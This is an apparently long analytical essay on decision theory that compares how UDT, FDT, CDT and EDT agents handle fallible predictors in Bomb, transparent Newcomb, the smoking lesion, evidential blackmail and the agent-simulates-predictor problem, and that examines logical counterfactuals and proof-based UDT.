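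The strength of our reaction to the case may have little to do with predictors. One commenter imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death whoever presses it. The commenter expected most people to refuse, although no predictor is involved and the risk is negligible. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and allowing a higher error rate. If the predictor is wrong 1 percent of the time, then on average a policy of taking Left costs $10 and a policy of paying $100 to avoid the fine costs $99. A critic will still say that an agent facing the fine should pay, but it is harder to call taking Left insane.

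### Could the agent be the simulation?

Another reply to MacAskill is that the agent isn't certain of its situation. If the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb, an agent who sees a bomb might be that simulation. It would not know whether taking Left would kill it or lead the predictor to leave the real box empty, so Guaranteed Payoffs would not apply.

Neal argues that this doubt could lead even a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Scott Aaronson gave an early version of the argument in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, where he argued that any reliable predictor would have to reproduce the whole person. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* extends the idea to transparent boxes, where it would make CDT and EDT agents behave as if they were updateless.

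The argument is much weaker in Bomb than in Newcomb's problem because the stakes are the other way round. The simulation can save the real agent only $100 by taking Left, while the real agent would lose its life. Suppose that a CDT agent thinks it equally likely to be either one and cares what happens to the real agent. If the real agent would pay on seeing a bomb, the expected gain from taking Left is

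½ × $100 − ½ × (*D* − $100) = $100 − *D*/2.

The agent should therefore pay unless it values its life at less than $200.

One defender claimed that an agent who sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation. This is true of an agent that would take Left, since its simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does. But an agent that would pay sees a bomb whether it is simulated or real, so its odds of being the simulation are about even. A CDT agent that considers that it might be a simulation therefore has a good reason to choose whichever option it already expects to choose, so the argument doesn't determine whether it should take Left or pay.

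As in Newcomb's problem, the argument fails if the simulation does not care about the real agent. Dai considered an agent that cares only about itself, and concluded that it would take Right. Left will kill it if it is real, and if it is the simulation, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, whichever option it takes. UDT cannot represent such an agent's preferences, because a UDT utility function ranks whole histories of the world and cannot single out one copy as "me". Dai thought that this could be a real problem for UDT as a theory for humans, though not for designing an AI. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. Dai agreed, but was not sure what to say to someone who had made no such commitment.

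Many predictors do not simulate anyone. A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box a person will pick, which might involve only a small part of the brain. The same commenter joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether the person knew and accepted it. A predictor could also examine an agent's code and prove what it will do. In these cases, nobody inside the predictor is looking at a bomb, so an agent that sees one knows that it is not itself a simulation. The defender who thought the agent was almost certainly a simulation accepted that an agent who knows this should take Right.

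Whether a UDT agent takes Left depends on whether the prediction is tied to how it would respond to exactly what it now sees. If the predictor's calculation reliably gives the same answer as the agent's own, the agent still takes Left, however she reaches that answer. But a simulation of the agent is not enough to make it take Left. Suppose the simulation sees the boxes against a red wall, while the real agent sees them against a blue one. The agent can adopt a policy of taking Left if the wall is red and paying if it is blue. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor plants no bomb, and if she makes a mistake the agent loses only $100. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* made a similar point about Newcomb's problem: an agent that might be the simulated one should take one box, but it can take both if it learns that the simulated program differs from its own, even if only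 by a comment in the code.

Some defenders say that the agent could be merely hypothetical even if there is no simulation, because the predictor has to consider what the agent would do. Schwarz replied to this claim in the case of blackmail, writing that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That seems right, because a hypothetical person isn't looking at anything. Defenders can instead say that the agent's answer also matters in the forecast, but then they are again relying on the claim about policies that critics reject.

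### Transparent Newcomb with errors

Mistaken forecasts do much less harm in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when the agent sees that the second box is full. Suppose the forecast is wrong with probability *e* under every policy.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff | With *e* = 1% |
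|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 × (1 − *e*) + $1,000 × *e* | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 × (1 − *e*) | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,001,000 × *e* + $1,000 × (1 − *e*) | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $1,001,000 × *e* | $10,010 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the same two figures for the best policy and for the policy of CDT and EDT agents, who always take both boxes. The best policy does better as long as the predictor is wrong less than 49.975 percent of the time, the same threshold as in Parfit's hitchhiker.

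An agent with the best policy sees an empty box 1 percent of the time. It then takes both boxes, as CDT and EDT also recommend, and gets $1,000. Following the policy costs it nothing here, because the forecast was about what it would do if it saw a full box.

Even this agent may not be able to tell that the predictor was wrong. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, everyone who has seen a full box has left the $1,000 behind. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, presumably because they thought they would have left the $1,000 too if their box had been full. Since the predictor has been right whenever anyone could check, they were probably wrong about themselves. An agent that can read its own code is better placed to know what it would have done.

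We can make the problem more like Bomb by changing what the predictor forecasts. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when that box is *empty*. The best policy is then to take only the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. With a 1 percent error rate, this policy earns $990,990 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. But one in a hundred agents who follow it finds the second box empty, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing, a sacrifice as pointless as the death in Bomb. Someone who would leave the $1,000 but would not take Left must object to the size of the loss, since the two cases otherwise have the same structure.

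Blackmail by a fallible predictor has this structure too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their FDT agent refuses to pay even though it knows the blackmailer misjudged it.

### Observations that never occur

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take Left never sees a bomb, so its policy never kills it. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that the cases in which FDT agents do worse than CDT agents are then logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. MacAskill likewise gives his predictor a tiny error rate so that the deadly situation can arise.

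If the predictor is perfect, some observations can never occur for an agent who follows a given policy, yet the policy still has to assign an action to them. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who predicts perfectly never takes someone to town who would refuse to pay once there. If we ask whether a person who never pays acts rationally in town, we are supposing that they reached a place they could not have reached. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the question has no useful answer. It is also unclear what the driver is predicting when she leaves such a person behind, because she has to consider a situation that cannot happen.

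The Alignment Forum's entry *Perfect Predictor* reports a proposed solution in which the driver predicts how the agent would respond to an *input* that represents being in town. *A Short Note on UDT* draws the same distinction between what an agent does in a situation and what it does when it receives an input representing that situation. A program can return an answer to the input "you are in town" even if it would never truthfully receive that input in a world with a perfect driver. The driver can work out that the answer is "refuse" and drive away. This fits UDT, which Dai defined in terms of input strings from the start.

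A comment under *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* reaches a similar result in two steps. The agent first finds every place in the world where its decision occurs, including a perfect predictor, and only then works out what would follow from each possible decision. This way, it doesn't have to start by assuming that what it sees is really happening.

An agent could still receive an input that its policy seems to rule out, such as seeing a bomb in Left when it would take Left anyway. Then either the predictor is imperfect or the input is misleading, perhaps because it comes from the predictor's own calculation. An agent that gives any probability to the predictor being imperfect has to weigh that possibility as it would in the original Bomb case.

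EDT has more trouble here because it conditions on what the agent sees and does. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the probability of seeing a full box and then taking both is zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes and the agent might take both boxes, the probability is positive. EDT then assigns a payoff of $1,001,000 to taking both boxes, however rare the mistakes are. A UDT agent never conditions on seeing the full box, so it can compare policies whether or not the predictor is perfect.

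A small error rate also gives the question about the hitchhiker a clear meaning. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, she gives the hitchhiker a lift whether or not he would pay. Otherwise, she predicts perfectly. With the usual amounts, a policy of refusing to pay costs $999,900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Without this exception, the costs would be $1,000,000 and $1,000. Paying is still the better policy by almost the same margin, but now one in every 10,000 people who would refuse reaches town and must decide whether to pay.

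## When does an imperfect prediction depend on the agent's choice at all?

The thresholds for cooperation assume that *c* and *d* differ because the forecast actually depends on the choice. This is easy to accept if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure, because two runs of one program on the same input must give the same answer. Most fallible predictors are cruder. They may use a rough model of the agent, watch someone who thinks similarly, or look for a sign that tends to accompany one of the choices. A UDT or FDT agent has to decide which of these forecasts would have changed if its own answer had been different.

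### An opponent who copies 80 percent of the time

Soares and Fallenstein pose the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph they want the agent to use has the agent's algorithm, A(), at the top, with arrows to the agent's action and the opponent's action. The opponent's action also has an arrow from a random variable, X, which equals "copy" with probability 0.8 and "reverse" with probability 0.2. Arrows run from both actions to the agent's payoff.

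To evaluate cooperation, the agent sets A() to "cooperate" and follows the arrows. Its own action becomes "cooperate", and so does the opponent's if X is "copy". Cooperating therefore yields 1.6 on average and defecting yields 1.4, the same as with any predictor that is 80 percent accurate. A CDT agent instead sets the node for its own action. That node lies below the point where the arrows divide, so the opponent's action does not change and the agent defects.

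The opponent's errors come entirely from X, which the agent's answer does not influence, so the agent can vary A() while the error rate stays at 20 percent. If the opponent copied cooperation more reliably than defection, the graph would need a separate error rate for each.

However, the agent isn't given such a graph. A detailed description of the world mentions molecules or transistors, not algorithms, so the agent must first work out which physical processes carry out its own algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a copy might be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. But a search for exact copies at least has a definite target, since two programs either always give the same answers or they don't. An 80 percent copier isn't an exact copy, so even if a search found the part of it that consults A(), the agent would still have to work out what the rest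 of the program does with the answer.

The copier is also an easy case, because its program refers directly to the agent's algorithm. A psychologist's notes about the agent do not, and neither does the mind of another player who reasons in a similar way. In Soares and Fallenstein's most realistic example, an AI system plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict its choice with 90 percent accuracy. They might make this prediction by tracing its code or by observing its past behavior, and the graph would differ between the two cases.

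The agent can't determine which graph is right from statistics about past games. Suppose two players went to the same school, which taught all its pupils to cooperate or taught them all to defect, and each player independently follows this teaching about 89 percent of the time. They then choose alike in 80 percent of games, just as the agent and the copier do. But in this graph the arrows run from the school to each player, and none runs from A() to the opponent's action. Setting A() therefore doesn't change the opponent's action, so the agent should defect.

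### Signs and forecasts

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters *subjunctive dependence*, which covers both logical and causal dependence. Their example is two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, though not certain, because a cosmic ray could have disturbed either machine. Similarly, an imperfect model of an agent leaves the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". If both calculators happen to be pink, that match is only a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

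The standard test of this distinction is the smoking lesion problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99 percent of those who have it. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 percent of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and surviving is worth $1,000,000. The probabilities and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, and cancer to an empty box.

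An EDT agent that treats Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike takes one box and refrains from smoking for the same reason. A CDT agent takes both boxes and smokes, also for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent takes one box but smokes. Its graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the output of its procedure to the forecast, while its graph for the lesion problem has an arrow from that output to smoking but none to the cancer.

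In this calculation, the lesion changes what the agent wants. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and an agent without it values smoking at −$1, so there are two possible procedures, and the agent cannot tell which one is controlling its body. Let *p* be its probability of having the lesion. Supposing that the procedure for smoking-lovers returns "smoke" changes neither *p* nor the risk of cancer. Smoking therefore comes out ahead by *p* × $1,000, the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that this procedure is in control.

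A CDT agent can also see that the two problems differ. Suppose it could bind itself, before the predictor studies it, to take one box, and, before any cancer develops, never to smoke. It would make the first commitment because doing so would cause a favorable forecast, but it would not make the second because giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. This test does not rely on logical dependence, so a critic of FDT can use it too. However, it works only for forecasts that the agent can influence before they are made.

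Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the lesion problem. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation could be accurate only if the EDT agent lived among people who decide differently and knew neither this nor its own desires. So the case is a poor argument against EDT, but it still shows that FDT requires the agent to know, before it starts to calculate, whether a correlation comes from something like a forecast or something like a lesion.

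### Cases in between

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no sharp line separates a predictor from a mere statistical correlation. Imagine a physical feature, S, that inclines people to take one box and also, through an ordinary causal process, puts money in the opaque box. S resembles the lesion in the Smoking Lesion problem, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone checks for S and puts money in the box for anyone who has it, because such people tend to take one box. There now seems to be a predictor, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box, although the statistics are the same.

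We can fill in the steps between these cases with observers who understand less and less of what they are doing, until the observer is just a mechanism that responds to S. Or we can make S gradually more complicated until it amounts to a simulation of the agent. FDT's recommendation has to change somewhere along the way. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could determine whether someone should take one box or two.

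FDT may not change its recommendation as soon as a person is involved. Someone who only checks for S has no model of the agent's reasoning, and her forecast would have been the same whatever the agent concluded. On this reading, she is part of a lesion-like process, and FDT still recommends taking both boxes. The recommendation would still change, but in the second sequence, where S grows into a simulation.

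One reply is that CDT's recommendations change in the same way. Suppose a biased coin decides how the opaque box gets its contents. With probability *r*, a sensor fills it in response to the choice itself, and otherwise yesterday's forecast determines what is inside. Both methods match the agent's choice 99 percent of the time. Under CDT, only the sensor gives a reason to take one box, and the expected gain from doing so is

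*r* × 0.98 × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

CDT therefore switches from two boxes to one when *r* rises above about 0.1 percent, even though the accuracy never changes. Few people would count this against CDT. At the switching point, the two options are worth the same, so what the agent stands to gain changes gradually even though its choice changes suddenly.

FDT can use the same formula, with *r* as the probability that the forecast comes from something that tracks the agent's procedure. With Newcomb's payoffs, an FDT agent takes one box if it is more than about 0.1 percent confident of this. The threshold is much higher for the 80 percent copier, where the gap is 0.6 and the agent needs a gap above 0.5. It should cooperate only if it is more than 83 percent confident that the opponent is copying it and does not merely share its schooling. When the reward is large compared with the sacrifice, an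 agent can often cooperate without knowing exactly what kind of predictor it faces.

This reply covers cases where the agent is uncertain about the facts. MacAskill's sequence is harder because we can suppose that the agent knows every physical detail of S and still can't say whether S carries out its algorithm. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether the two machines compute the same function depends on how people there use the sign, which nothing inside the machine determines. The functions are the same if the sign marks positive numbers there, and different if it means what it does here.

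A defender can answer that the agent doesn't need to know whether the two functions are the same, only how to infer the forecast from its own answer. This works for the foreign calculator, because changing the sign of either calculator's display always gives the other's. But a rough model gets some answers right for reasons unrelated to how the agent reached them, so the agent would also need an account of how much of the model's success is due to dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares do not have one, and they call the problem of inferring such dependence from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

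### Intervening on the output

One possible repair is to keep Yudkowsky and Soares's approach, in which the agent intervenes on its procedure's output and changes only what is downstream of that output in the graph. Another is to condition on the output, as EDT does with actions, and take every correlation with it into account. The two repairs lead to different choices when two players are similar but not identical.

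The case against intervening is that it can lead two agents that approximate UDT to defect against each other. No real agent can follow UDT exactly, because the calculation is too large. Real agents would have to use shortcuts, and two agents built by different people would use different ones. Suppose that two such agents meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a graph of the situation, arrows run from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, and from each approximation to that agent's action. An agent that intervenes on the output of its own approximation cuts the arrow from the ideal theory. The other agent's approximation isn't downstream of its own, so the agent treats the other's action as fixed and defects. The other agent reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

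If this is right, the slightest difference between two peers' programs is enough to remove the logical dependence between them. The published definitions seem to lead to this problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later paper on FDT, describes the dependence as holding between implementations of the same mathematical function, and two approximations that differ at all are different functions. The agents could allow for some chance that they are running exactly the same approximation, but there are so many ways to approximate a theory that this chance would be very small.

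Even identical programs can choose differently if they receive different inputs. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026), 1,000 identical agents each know their own serial number. Any of them can pay $1 to volunteer, and if at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1,000,000. The post suggests that an FDT agent that chooses single actions would treat the others' decisions as independent of its own because their inputs differ, so nobody would volunteer. Choosing whole policies solves this, as it did for Dai's numbered copies. The agents can adopt a policy in which only one serial number volunteers, which is worth about $999,000 to each of them on average before they learn their numbers. But this solution requires the agents to share code, so it does not help two approximations that differ.

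Defenders of intervening could reply that a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is simple, so both agents might apply the ideal theory to it exactly and save their shortcuts for harder problems. The graph could then have a separate node for "the ideal theory on easy problems", which both agents would share. Alternatively, each agent could regard itself as trying to return whatever the ideal theory recommends, and intervene on that recommendation. The other agent's action would then match that recommendation to the extent that its approximation is accurate. It is less clear what justifies an agent in intervening on a theory that it is not running.

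Another response is that critics take the nodes too literally. A logical node is a device for usefully modeling what happens when the agent decides, and different agents may draw their models differently. Two similar programs could share a node if treating them as one gives good predictions. But similarity comes in degrees, so the agent must judge how much is enough, which brings back the question the graph was meant to answer.

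The objection is less serious for Newcomb's problem than for games between peers. If a predictor studies this particular agent, including its shortcuts, her model is downstream of the agent's own approximation in the graph, with some noise added, just as the 80 percent copier's action is. The agent can then intervene on the approximation's output and take one box. The case for taking one box is weaker if the predictor knows only that the agent is trying to follow UDT and works out for herself what UDT recommends, even though her accuracy might be the same.

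### Conditioning on the output

An agent that conditions on its own procedure's output estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate if that output is "cooperate" and how likely if it is "defect". The agent doesn't have to identify copies or decide which nodes to share. Any similarity between the two players' procedures contributes to the difference between these probabilities.

How well this works depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose each player's approximation gives the ideal theory's answer 90 percent of the time, and the two err independently. If the agent has no idea what the ideal theory recommends, it estimates an 82 percent chance that the other player cooperates if it cooperates itself, and an 18 percent chance if it defects. The gap is 64 percentage points, above the 50 these payoffs require, so the agent cooperates.

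Now suppose the agent becomes 90 percent confident that the ideal theory recommends cooperation. The two probabilities are then about 89 percent and 50 percent, so the gap falls to 0.39, and defecting is worth an average of 2.0, compared with 1.78 for cooperating. If the agent were certain of the ideal recommendation, its own choice would tell it nothing about the other player, and the gap would be zero. So although conditioning is more tolerant of small differences between programs, its recommendation depends on how much the agent has already worked out. A UDT agent might avoid this by judging its options as it would have before thinking about the question, but it would then have to be updateless about mathematics as well as about its observations.

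The best-known objection to conditioning is that the agent may also respond to correlations it should ignore. Soares and Fallenstein's *evidential blackmail* is a cleaner test of this than the smoking lesion, because knowing its own desires doesn't help the agent. (Yudkowsky and Soares use a version about termites.) An AI agent that trades stocks has heard a rumor about a company's chief executive and thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay if it received a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message also explains this rule.

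An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, lose $100 million | No message, lose $150 million | $100.2 million |
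| Refuse if the message comes | No message, lose nothing | Message comes, lose $150 million | $0.6 million |

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on the scandal, and the FDT agent refuses because its answer affects whether it gets the message but not whether there is a scandal.

The trick works only if the researcher is extraordinarily accurate, which is easy to miss when prediction is assumed to be perfect. Suppose the researcher's forecasts are wrong 1 percent of the time, whatever the agent would do. Scandals are so rare that most of the messages sent to an agent that refuses would come from mistaken forecasts when there was no scandal. If the agent gets the message and refuses, the chance of a scandal is only 28 percent, and the expected loss is about $43 million. Paying costs about $100 million, so even an EDT agent refuses. At 99.9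 percent accuracy, the chance rises to 80 percent and the expected loss to $120 million, so the agent pays. It switches from refusing to paying when the error rate falls below about 0.2 percent, which is half the probability of a scandal. EDT can therefore be exploited this way, but only by a predictor far more accurate than most of those in this literature.

Choosing a policy in advance removes the problem. Before the message comes, the agent conditions on each of the two policies in the table. The probability of a scandal is 0.4 percent under both, so the agent compares $100.2 million with $0.6 million and decides to refuse. When the message arrives, it keeps to that policy. The harmful correlation between paying and good news exists only among agents that have received the message, and an updateless agent never considers only those agents.

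The policy itself could still be evidence of something bad. If agents with a policy of refusing tended to invest in badly run companies, conditioning on that policy would raise the probability of a scandal. The effect would have to be very large, because paying becomes the better policy only if refusers face a scandal about 67 percent of the time. In the smoking lesion problem, a far smaller correlation is enough, and planning ahead does not help. The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so a policy of smoking is just as strong evidence of the lesion as smoking is. To justify smoking, an agent that conditions has to argue that it already knows its desires and that smoking adds no further evidence. Choosing in advance therefore protects a conditioning agent only against correlations that arise from what it observes, and the correlations between its policy and the kind of agent it is remain.

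Conditioning also has difficulty with outputs that the agent never gives, because it is undefined for events with probability zero. Giving those outputs a small probability may not help. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *cosmic ray problem*, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits it and makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes $1. It then reasons that if it takes $100, it must have been hit and can expect to lose $900 overall, so it takes the $1, which confirms its belief. An agent that conditions on its procedure's output could make the same mistake, because an output it hardly ever gives may be a sign that something has gone wrong.

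In predictor problems, an agent that almost never defects can therefore have an unreliable estimate of *d*. The agent wants to know how the predictor treats ordinary defectors, but it learns from conditioning how the predictor treats an agent like itself that has malfunctioned. Yudkowsky and Soares chose not to base FDT on conditioning because nobody had defined conditional probabilities for false logical sentences.

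### Do logical counterfactuals exist?

Intervening avoids conditional probabilities, but the agent still has to suppose that a fixed computation returns something it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of this kind of supposition, and describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that the problem is both philosophical and difficult. She herself goes further and believes that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, so the theory is ill-defined and nobody will be able to formalize it adequately.

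Her argument concerns statements about what computer programs do. Take a standard system of mathematics that can prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, halts and returns this value". The counterfactuals she has in mind conflict with such statements. For example, one might suppose that a program returns "two boxes" when it actually returns "one box". The system can already prove that the program returns "one box", so adding the supposition creates a contradiction and, as in Schwarz's objection, anything follows.

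Many philosophers would expect this result. Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that, on the orthodox view, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. Whales are mammals by nature, so on this view it is true both that if whales were fish they would behave differently and that if whales were fish they would behave just as they do. An agent cannot compare two actions if every claim about what would follow from one of them is true. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also treats the lack of a theory of such statements as a challenge to FDT, separate from its counterintuitive advice.

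An earlier post, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, presents Taylor's puzzle from the agent's side. A robot learns that its source code is A. It believes it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A with the same observations and finds that the program returns X. If the robot asks what would have happened had it taken Y, it must suppose either that its code would not have been A or that A would not have returned X.

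Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it doesn't save any trouble to give up the first fact by having the agent imagine running a different decision function. This approach looks safer because a robot could have had different code, and Schwarz's suggestion that the agent suppose itself to be a different kind of agent has the same appeal. But the predictor studied the agent's actual function, so the agent must also imagine that the predictor forecasts that function as though it behaved like the imagined one, which is another false supposition about a fixed computation. The agent can avoid this supposition if changing its code would also have changed what the predictor examined. The dependence is then causal, however, and doesn't extend to forecasts that others made from an independent source.

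Yudkowsky and Soares defend this kind of reasoning by saying that people manage it well enough. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although the supposition may well be contradictory. And an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how a particular predictor's forecast would change. But the comparison with mathematicians is not quite fair, because they don't know whether the conjecture is false, and they stop asking what would follow if it were once someone proves it. An agent that has worked out its own answer is like a mathematician after the proof. The example fits an agent that is still unsure what it will return, so it supports conditioning better than intervening.

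*Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) gives a stronger answer, using counterfactuals about impossible computations that are plainly not all true. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of logic is valid, or whether an arbitrary program halts. Jenny counts it as true that if an algorithm could decide validity, then an algorithm could also decide halting. But it is false that an algorithm could then also decide every truth of arithmetic, which is a harder problem. So an impossible supposition can have some consequences and lack others.

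Computer scientists make sense of such statements by imagining a program that is given correct answers to the first problem, and asking what else it could then compute. We can do something similar with a predictor whose program calls the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. We replace what the subroutine returns with "two boxes", run the rest of the program, and see what it forecasts. This also works for the 80 percent copier, since we can replace A()'s answer and leave X alone. But the method gives no result for a forecaster whose rough model never calls the agent's algorithm, because there is nothing to replace. Jenny's examples are therefore evidence against the claim that all such counterfactuals are empty, but they don't provide the counterfactuals an agent needs when it faces a typical imperfect predictor.

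Another possible answer is that counterfactuals belong to the simplified models that agents use for planning, not to complete descriptions of the world. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) makes this point with a parable. A delivery robot launches a pizza on a route that takes an hour, and the customer sues because another route would have taken 15 minutes. As evidence, the customer presents a simulation of the launch alone. The robot objects that a complete simulation of its station, including its own programming, could never show it choosing the other route. The judge accepts the customer's simulation, which is the kind every working robot uses to plan. A robot that tried to plan with a complete simulation would simulate itself starting a simulation, and so on until it ran out of memory.

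The parable is a good reply to the claim that determinism makes counterfactuals meaningless. It would defend CDT just as well, and Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT is also underspecified, since an agent's action is physically the work of many transistors rather than a single node. The customer could leave the robot's programming out of the simulation because nothing on the pizza's path depended on it, but in Newcomb's problem the contents of the box do depend on the agent's programming. The agent takes both boxes if its planning model leaves the programming out and treats the forecast as fixed, and takes one if the model keeps a link between the choice and the forecast. The parable explains why an agent may use a partial model, but it gives no rule for choosing between these two.

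Others grant that the definition is inadequate and try to work around it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that FDT may be underdefined but argues that people can build well-defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that replaces the graph with a search for proofs, but this version has its own problems.

jessicata limits her attack to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares defined it in 2017, and explicitly sets aside UDT, timeless decision theory and versions that condition on logical facts. An agent that is uncertain what its procedure will return can assign probabilities to the possible answers and to the forecasts that would accompany them, without supposing anything it knows to be false. It can treat the 80 percent copier, the rough model and the similar mind in the same way, as long as it has some estimate of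 how often each one matches. But it then has to live with EDT's difficulty over policies that are themselves bad signs, and it can use the method only for as long as it has not worked out its own answer.

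## What goes wrong when the agent can out-compute its predictor?

A powerful agent can work out the predictor's forecast too early, just as it can its own answer. If the agent can read and run the predictor's program, it can learn the forecast without opening any box, and this extra thinking can cost it $999,000.

Gary Drescher proposed the standard example in April 2010, under the name *agent simulates predictor*. (He credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemmas with a similar difficulty.) An agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual opaque box. It has the predictor's source code and enough computing power to run it. The predictor also has the agent's code but is far too slow to run it, so it has to reason about the agent in general terms:

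1. The agent will simulate the predictor, so it will know the forecast before it chooses.
2. An agent that knows the forecast will treat the contents of the box as fixed.
3. With the contents fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
4. The agent will therefore take both boxes, and the opaque box should stay empty.

The agent runs the simulation, finds that the predictor has forecast two-boxing, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. A slower agent that could not run the simulation would know only that the forecast was likely to match its choice. It would therefore take one box, and a predictor that foresaw this would give it $1,000,000. The faster agent ends up with less money even though the predictor is right in both cases and is imperfect only in being slow.

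UDT was supposed to prevent losses of this kind. In transparent Newcomb, a UDT agent sees what the box holds and follows its policy anyway, because it does not update on what it sees. Here the agent learned the forecast by calculating, not by observing, and Dai's original theory puts no limit on what an agent may calculate. Under that theory, the agent even has to examine the predictor's routine to judge what would follow from each answer it could give. Once the agent has run that routine to the end, the forecast is a mathematical fact that does not change when the agent supposes a different choice.

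One could object that such a predictor is no better than a rock, because its output does not depend on the agent's decision, so the agent has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Drescher granted that there is no dependence in the sense that UDT then used. But he questioned whether that was the right sense for making decisions, and we cannot answer that by appealing to what UDT itself recommends.

### Choosing by searching for proofs

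To see where the agent's reasoning goes wrong, we need a version of UDT that is precise enough to prove things about. Soares and Fallenstein describe one, called proof-based UDT. It takes a program E() that computes how things turn out, the agent's own program A(), a list of policies, and a list of outcomes from best to worst. It also uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The algorithm is short:

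1. Start with the best outcome.
2. For each policy in turn, check whether PA proves "if A() returns this policy, then E() returns this outcome". If it does, return the policy and stop.
3. If no policy passes, move to the next-best outcome and repeat.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

In retro blackmail, for example, the agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million. There is no proof that an agent that pays loses nothing, because the researcher's calculation would also return "pay". There is a proof that an agent that refuses loses nothing, so the algorithm refuses. It doesn't have to be told that the researcher is running a copy of its code, because any proof about E() has to trace the copies, wherever they are and whatever language they are in. This avoids the need to draw a graph of logical dependence.

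To check whether a proof of any length exists, the algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best choice, not give a practical method for finding it. The algorithm also has no basis for choosing when outcomes are a matter of chance, or when PA is too weak to prove what would happen.

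A more serious problem is that anything follows from a contradiction, so if PA can prove that a program will not return a certain policy, it can also prove that returning that policy would lead to any outcome. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns "Low", where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program does not return "Medium", so it can also prove that returning "Medium" would lead to an outcome of 3. Proof-based UDT may then conclude that "Medium" is the program's best policy.

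The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself. Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not choose a certain policy. PA could then also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, so the agent would choose it unless it had already found another policy that leads there. That choice would make the first proof's conclusion false, which is impossible because PA does not prove falsehoods.

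An agent without an oracle has to act on the first proofs it finds, so it can mislead itself. In Newcomb's problem, it might prove that taking one box yields nothing before it proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It would then take both boxes, and the first conclusion would be vacuously true because the agent does not take one box.

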